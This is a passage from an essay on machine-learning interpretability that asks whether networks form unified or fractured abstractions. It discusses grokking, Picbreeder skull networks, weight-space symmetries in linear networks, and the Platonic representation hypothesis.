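Feucht and colleagues' results create a further difficulty because the 28 shared neurons formed in a general-purpose language model, without the special conditions of the grokking experiments. Freeborn could reasonably reply that limited capacity provided the pressure, as Goodfire suggests, but the thesis would then fit almost any finding after the fact, which is also the mixed view's weakness. To avoid this, one could train small language models with different amounts of weight decay and arithmetic, predict which would share neurons between sums and months, and then check.

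The thesis is also ambiguous when more than one simple regularity fits the same data, as with planetary orbits. Newton's law is a simple regularity, but so are Kepler's ellipses, which are enough to predict a planet's position. Pressure for simplicity would lead a network to learn about forces only if they made its predictions better or its solution shorter. The thesis therefore needs to specify which regularity the training rewards, as well as whether one exists.

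The order of events is probably the part of the thesis that matters most for the orderly view. In the grokking experiments, the network fitted its training data first and found the general rule later, when something other than the loss on those data favoured it. The unified mechanism resulted from that pressure and did not guide learning from the start. But the network seems to have learned to represent numbers as positions on a circle along with the rotation algorithm that uses this representation. For this abstraction, the question of what caused it may be nearly the same as the question of what caused the unification.

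### Whether many rules can make one abstraction

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that networks are best understood as large collections of heuristics. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local and interpretable function learned from the training data, such as a lookup or a logical "and". Later layers combine the outputs of earlier heuristics, and a network generalises by combining them in new ways. On this view, enough heuristics can together implement a world model, so a network can be a bag of heuristics and also have a world model.

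This seems right about Othello-GPT, and Freeborn gives a simpler example. A small network learned the surface of a doughnut from 262,144 sampled points. It built the surface from many flat pieces. None of the pieces has a hole, but the surface they form together has exactly one. Freeborn accepts that local computations can capture real structure if they fit together coherently.

The essay also admits the hypothesis's main weakness, which is that almost any computation can be broken down into a large enough bag of heuristics. Even the school method of addition consists of 100 lookups and some rules for carrying. Researchers also find simple rules more easily than complex ones, so the published evidence probably overstates how much of a network consists of simple rules. To be informative, the hypothesis has to predict something about how the rules combine.

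A system can form an abstraction even if the steps leading to it are a patchwork of separate rules. Claude's separate lookups for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 could both lead to the same state for "ends in 5", and that state is an abstraction if later layers use it in the same way wherever it came from. But having many accurate rules doesn't guarantee an abstraction. The New York models failed this kind of test because different routes to the same corner didn't lead to equivalent states.

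Beckmann and Queloz make a related case about understanding, which they divide into three kinds: having a feature that connects the different appearances of one thing, representing facts about the world and tracking changes in them, and finding a principle that connects many facts. The kinds build on each other, but a model that reaches the third keeps its cruder mechanisms. Memorised phrases, heuristics and general principles can operate in parallel, and which of them produces the answer can vary from task to task. Beckmann and Queloz therefore think we should ask which mechanism is responsible for a particular ability, and that it's a mistake to ask whether language models as a class understand things.

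A critic could object that this makes understanding too easy to attribute, since nearly any large model will contain some general mechanism. But people also rely on several methods at once. A physicist catches a ball without solving equations of motion, and most adults remember that 6 + 9 is 15 instead of working it out. It would be odd to conclude that they don't understand motion or addition. The stronger objection is that a model that relies on many partial rules is harder to trust. Checking some sums is evidence about the others if one mechanism handles them all, but may reveal little if separate rules do. A model with separate rules can answer ordinary questions correctly until it meets a case those rules don't cover.

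## Whether equal behaviour means equal abstractions

Two networks can give the same answer to every question and still differ inside, as the colour sorter and the lookup table do. But those examples were invented, and training might never produce such a pair. If it does, we can't tell from a network's answers alone which abstractions it has formed.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, criticise an attitude that they call representational optimism, which people seldom state outright. As an argument, it might go like this:

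1. Networks perform better as they get larger and train on more data.
2. How well a network performs depends on its representations.
3. So as networks perform better, their representations become better organised.

The first two claims are fairly uncontroversial. But the conclusion also requires that only well-organised representations can support very good performance, and a single pair of networks with identical outputs could refute that.

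### One skull, two networks

Kumar and colleagues found such a pair among networks that draw pictures. Each network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position, its distance from the centre and a constant, and returns the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces one picture, which shows everything the network does. Each hidden neuron also has a value for every pixel, so its values can be plotted as a picture too.

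People bred the first network on a website called Picbreeder. The site showed a user 15 pictures, and the user picked one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then mutated and combined the networks that generated them, sometimes adding a neuron or a connection, and showed the next generation. Users could publish their pictures and breed new ones from other people's. The site set no target, and one line of descent happened to produce a picture of a skull.

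To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues rearranged the bred network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained the network by gradient descent to match the colours of all 65,536 pixels. After 100,000 steps, the copy's skull looked identical to the original.

In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. Different neurons show the overall shape of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The whole network contains only 24 distinct patterns, because many of its neurons pass along an earlier pattern. The trained copy has far more patterns, and most look like irregular, finely detailed patchworks that don't resemble a skull. None of its 12 layers before the output shows left-right symmetry.

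The researchers also varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the copy, changing a weight usually distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. The published examples are a selection, but the researchers also released the full set. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) gives a general account of this kind of difference, in which two representations can be equivalent on observed data but disagree under intervention.

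### Fractured, entangled, unified and factored

Kumar and colleagues call the copy's representation fractured and entangled. A representation is **fractured** if it splits one concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts. It is **entangled** if things that should be independent affect each other, for example if changing one weight alters both a person's hair colour and the trees behind them. The opposites are **unified** representations, which encode each regularity once and reuse it, and **factored** ones, which keep independent things separate.

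A simple case is |*x*|, the size of a number without its sign, which has a V-shaped graph. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use this function in their experiments. Here are two ways to compute it:

Unified: *k* · [max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*)]

Fractured: *a* · max(0, *x*) + *b* · max(0, −*x*)

If *k*, *a* and *b* are all 1, the two networks give the same output for every number. Halving *k* makes both arms of the V less steep, while halving *a* makes the V lopsided. If *a* also controlled the height of an unrelated curve, the second network would be entangled as well.

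### The controls

The copy might contain the same organisation as the bred network, but spread across neurons, as colour and shape were in the rotated colour sorter. To check this, Kumar and colleagues redrew each layer along its principal components, the directions in which its activity varies most. The copy then looked slightly more organised, but still far less so than the bred network. They also changed weights along random directions instead of one at a time, and the bred network still produced meaningful variations while the copy still produced distortions.

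These checks make a hidden rotation unlikely. They don't rule out the looser linear maps that Saha and colleagues used to find modules.

The bred networks also mix unusual activation functions, including a symmetric, bell-shaped one. Copies built only from ReLU units were disorganised too. The same contrast appeared with a butterfly and an apple. In the bred apple network, changing one weight swings the stem without affecting the rest of the image, while in the copy, weights that change the apple's size also change its stem.

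These results show that learned systems can behave identically but be organised differently. They are weaker evidence about how much disorganisation to expect in general, partly because the researchers judged disorganisation by eye.

### Objections to the skull

One objection is that the task did not require the copy to represent symmetry. Training included every pixel, so a table listing the colour of each of the 65,536 pixels would have scored perfectly. Freeborn would expect a patchwork in this sort of case. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on a huge number of skulls might eventually form a single representation of their symmetry, but they think it might instead accumulate more fractured pieces.

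The two networks also have very different histories. An ancestor of the bred skull became symmetric between iterations 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull, and its descendants built on that symmetry. So the comparison changes the learning algorithm, the growth from a small network and the presence of a target at once. Woolley and Stanley separated some of these factors in a 2011 experiment that gave the same evolutionary algorithm Picbreeder images as explicit targets, without people choosing. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that having a fixed target matters more than the choice of algorithm, although a larger network isn't necessarily a fractured one.

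Human choices also shaped the bred network. People tend to like symmetry, and a user who wants interesting offspring will favour networks in which small changes have interesting effects. The test that varies single weights therefore measures something close to what the users were selecting for. This makes the bred network a demanding standard for gradient descent, but it doesn't undermine the claim that a better-organised skull network exists. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models making the choices and got pictures distinct from the human ones. It aimed to recreate the conditions of the original site, not the quality of its representations, so it doesn't settle how much the human users mattered.

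The biggest leap in the argument is from a network that draws a skull to a language model. Kumar and colleagues' evidence for it is mostly inconsistent answers. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but failed to do the same with words.

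These failures suggest that the models used different mechanisms for what should be one task. But the failures are differences in behaviour, whereas the skull example was about networks that can differ inside even when they behave the same. Looking inside a model is a better test. For addition in Llama 3.1 8B, it gave a more favourable result, because the same 28 neurons did most of the computation for sums, months and weekdays.

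### Attempts to repair the representation

Kumar and colleagues didn't claim that gradient descent always produces fractured representations, and later work by an independent group supports their caution. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues kept the wiring of a bred network but retrained most of its weights from random values. The new network became partly organised, with many symmetric neurons. They then developed a pruning method that removes neurons similar to others in the same layer and retrains the rest. The method reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its patterns clearer and more symmetric.

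Do and colleagues scored each network by changing every weight slightly and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. Three standard pruning methods scored 0 at the same size, while theirs always scored above 0. Scores peaked at a different number of layers for each picture. This suggests that organisation depends on wiring and depth as well as on the choice between evolution and gradient descent. The score is flawed, however, because a weight that does almost nothing would pass the test.

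Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective instead. Two of the authors, Lehman and Stanley, also worked on the skull paper. The researchers first repeated the butterfly experiment and again got irregular, asymmetric neurons from ordinary gradient descent. They then added a helper network that tries to compress the main network's activity and reconstruct it. The main network minimises

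*L* = *L*_task + λ*L*_helper

where *L*_helper is the reconstruction error and λ sets its importance. In one version, the helper has to squeeze each neuron's whole picture through just two numbers, which is easier if the picture is regular. The helper itself learns only from the activity it already reconstructs best, so that it doesn't adapt to the irregular parts.

The successful networks had more symmetric neurons and clearer butterfly features, but results varied with the random starting weights. Sheppard and colleagues also tested the method on division modulo 97, another task that networks grok. With weight decay alone, the median run generalised after 98,000 steps. Adding the fastest version of the helper reduced this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the same version reduced the median from 1.255 million steps to 11,000, although two of its eight runs did not generalise within the limit.

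This directly intervenes on representations during training, but it doesn't isolate regularity as the cause. In one version, a helper with fixed random weights reduced the median from 98,000 steps to 33,000, while a helper that learned reduced it to 13,000. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from forcing activity into few dimensions.

### Whether organisation affects later learning

Even if a network's organisation doesn't affect its current behaviour, it may affect what the network can learn next. Lehman and Stanley tested this by training the picture networks on one region, such as the mouth, as it gradually opened and closed again. After each cycle, they measured how much the rest of the original picture had changed. Over 30 cycles, the bred networks preserved the rest of the picture better than ordinary trained networks did in all four tasks where the change suited their organisation.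 When the researchers instead trained the networks on a skull with an X painted on one side, every kind of network degraded badly.

The researchers had taken these changes from the bred networks' own weights, which might have favoured those networks. So they also had an image-editing model draw new versions of the skull, with an open mouth or a smaller nose. The bred network eventually forgot less on these versions too. But when measured pixel by pixel, the ordinary network became worse than the bred one only after 26 to 67 cycles, because the bred network's face shifted early on.

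The best evidence that organisation is responsible comes from networks trained by gradient descent. Encouraging left-right symmetry inside a butterfly network during its initial training reduced forgetting by 47%, while encouraging top-bottom symmetry, which butterflies lack, increased it. Training a standard network to copy which pixels the bred network treats as similar also helped in three of the four tasks.

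The test seems to measure entanglement more than fracture. In the fractured formula for |*x*|, training on positive numbers never changes *b*, so the network would not forget the left arm of the V after any number of cycles, even though it has no single representation of the slope.

### Inserting a matrix and its inverse

The skull is one example, but there is a general reason why behaviour doesn't determine representation. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked it out for linear networks with two layers of weights. Such a network multiplies its input by a matrix **W**₁ to get the representation, then by **W**₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix **Q**, replacing **W**₁ with **QW**₁ and **W**₂ with **W**₂**Q**⁻¹ changes the representation but not the output, because **Q**⁻¹**Q** cancels:

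**W**₂**Q**⁻¹**QW**₁ = **W**₂**W**₁

Suppose a network receives colour and shape as two numbers and has to report both, and **W**₁ and **W**₂ leave them unchanged. Let **Q** have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2).

| Picture | Original representation | After **Q** | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Red circle | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
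| Blue square | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (−3, −2) | (−1, −1) |

In the original network, the red square has a cosine similarity of 0 with both the red circle and the blue square. After **Q**, these similarities are 0.83 and −0.83. A researcher comparing the pictures would think that the new network represents mostly colour, although both networks give the same answers.

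This change doesn't affect the abstraction score. The step from circle to square is now (2, 2), but it's still the same for red and blue pictures, so the score for shape is still 1. More generally, multiplying by an invertible matrix keeps parallel steps parallel.

But a network can also carry information that its output ignores. Suppose the input has a third number, the product of colour and shape, and that the first layer multiplies it by *h* while the second gives it a weight of zero. The output is the same for every *h*, but the abstraction score for shape falls from 1 at *h* = 0 to 0 at *h* = 1, as in the earlier example with an interaction. Two networks can therefore behave identically on every input while only one has a shared direction for shape.

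Braun and colleagues found weights that solved a task about a hierarchy of items while the items' representations formed the outline of an elephant. They also trained a non-linear network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its answer to any training image.

### What ties behaviour to representation

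These examples show which solutions exist, but not which ones training finds. Braun and colleagues also asked what would favour representations that reflect the task. Accuracy on new data doesn't favour them, since networks that give the same output for every input are equally accurate. Neither does robustness to input noise, because the noise's effect depends only on the product **W**₂**W**₁.

Noise in the weights is different. With the noise in each layer scaled suitably, the average extra loss grows with

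‖**H**‖² + ‖**W**₂‖²

where **H** contains the representations of all the inputs, and the double bars mean that one squares all the entries and adds them up. For the original network with two inputs, this is 8 + 2 = 10. After **Q** it is 28 + 7 = 35. Carrying the unused interaction would add 4*h*² to the original total without improving the output, so the best value of *h* is 0. Minimising the total fixes all the similarities between representations, leaving only rotations and reflections free.

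Minimising the sum of the squared weights also fixes the similarities, but they then reflect the inputs as well as the task. Weight decay pushes networks towards this minimum, and training from small starting weights can also help. The digit network had task-related representations before the researchers reshaped it. In the digit experiments, noise in the weights did more damage to several kinds of expanded network than to the originals, as the linear theory suggests.

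This adds another specific cause to the mixed view. A representation can reflect the structure of a task because irrelevant or badly scaled activity is penalised, even if nothing in training rewards organisation as such. One could test this with the skull by retraining the copy with different amounts of noise in its weights and checking whether symmetry appears in earlier layers. The theory doesn't guarantee that it would, because the picture network is deep and non-linear.

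Evidence is mixed on how much the solutions found by training vary. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied thousands of networks on memory and decision tasks and reported that equally successful ones can have very different internal solutions. But *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) obtained solutions that standard training doesn't find only by penalising new networks for resembling earlier ones. Those solutions encoded the task's variables less linearly. Training may therefore favour some solutions without always producing the same one.

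### The case for convergence

Large models provide the main evidence on the other side. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises. The hypothesis is that as models grow and improve, their representations converge on a shared one that reflects the statistical structure of the world. Pictures and text are both projections of the same reality, so image models and language models should come to represent it in similar ways.

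A typical test might use 1,000 photographs with captions. For each photograph, researchers find the ten others that an image model represents most similarly, then find the ten captions that a language model represents as most similar to that photograph's caption. If three of the ten match on average, the score is 0.3, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The models don't need to have the same number of dimensions.

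Huh and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar representations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis in the early 2020s as a possible answer to this question. His premise was that most details of one part of the world don't matter far away. The exact positions of the molecules in a gas hardly affect anything at a distance, but its temperature and pressure do. A wide range of learners should therefore find it useful to represent temperature and pressure, and Wentworth expected the same to be true of many human concepts.

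In later work, Wentworth and David Lorell made the idea more exact with two conditions. A variable is a natural latent of a set of observations if the observations are independent given that variable, and if the variable can be worked out even when any one observation is missing. The bias of a coin roughly meets both conditions for 1,000 flips. Seeing some of the flips doesn't help someone who already knows the bias predict the others. Any 999 of the flips also give nearly the same estimate of the bias. If two learners' variables both meet these conditions for the same observations, each variable approximately determines the other.

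The shape of half the skull comes close to meeting the conditions, since either side of the picture reveals it and it accounts for most of what the two sides have in common. The trained copy contains this information, but apparently twice, in separate pieces. Wentworth's hypothesis concerns the information that learners share, not whether they store it once, so the copy isn't a clear counterexample.

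### Doubts about convergence

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that making networks wider or deeper can inflate their similarity scores. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairing of inputs between two models and measuring how far the real score exceeded the shuffled scores. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the upward trend then largely disappeared for measures of overall similarity but remained for measures based on nearest neighbours. The models represented the same inputs as close together, but at different distances.

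Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself may have removed the overall trend. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and use the highest score. If each model has 24 layers, that score is the highest of 576 and can be high by chance. Shi, Han and colleagues showed that correcting such a maximum can remove the trend, so whether models converge overall remains an open question.

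Another difficulty is that training may not be what makes models similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models had an average similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. This can happen because even random weights tend to keep similar inputs close together. The exact numbers are hard to interpret because the study used one of the overall measures that Gröger and colleagues criticised, but the result does show that a high score alone isn't evidence of learning. The trained models also agreed most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

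*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that "the same representation" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies which differences to ignore and which inputs to compare. If any linear map is allowed, the claim that two models share a representation can become almost trivial. With 1,000 sentences and 2,048 dimensions, for example, a linear map can usually turn one model's points into any other arrangement. Requiring equal distances would be too strict for models with different designs.

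### What a common cause would explain

If convergence remains after these corrections, the structure of the world is only one possible common cause. Models also share architectures, training objectives and much of their training text. Shared text can't explain agreement between a language model and an image model that never saw text, but that agreement could still partly reflect human interests, because people chose what to photograph and what to write about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the agreement comes from spurious correlations, and argues that researchers should study what representations do in a task.

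One could separate the candidate explanations by training different architectures on the same artificial world, and the same architecture on different worlds. If models formed similar abstractions when they shared a world, but not when they shared only an architecture, that would be good evidence that structure in the data explains which abstractions form.

Agreement between models wouldn't show that the structure they share is a hierarchy. Suppose one model places robin, sparrow, trout and salmon at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1, 2.5 and 3.5. Every animal has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but the first has two clearly separate groups, while the second spaces the animals almost evenly. Models could also agree perfectly about a circle of weekdays, which isn't a hierarchy.

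Convergence would not show logical consistency either, since two models could represent every sentence identically and still each classify a statement and its negation as true. It also wouldn't answer Kumar and colleagues' worry, because networks that learn in the same way might all converge on the same fractured organisation. One could test this by training picture networks from different random starts on one skull, then on ten, then on thousands. If their representations converged while symmetry still appeared only at the output, convergence would be a poor guide to how well the networks had organised what they learned.
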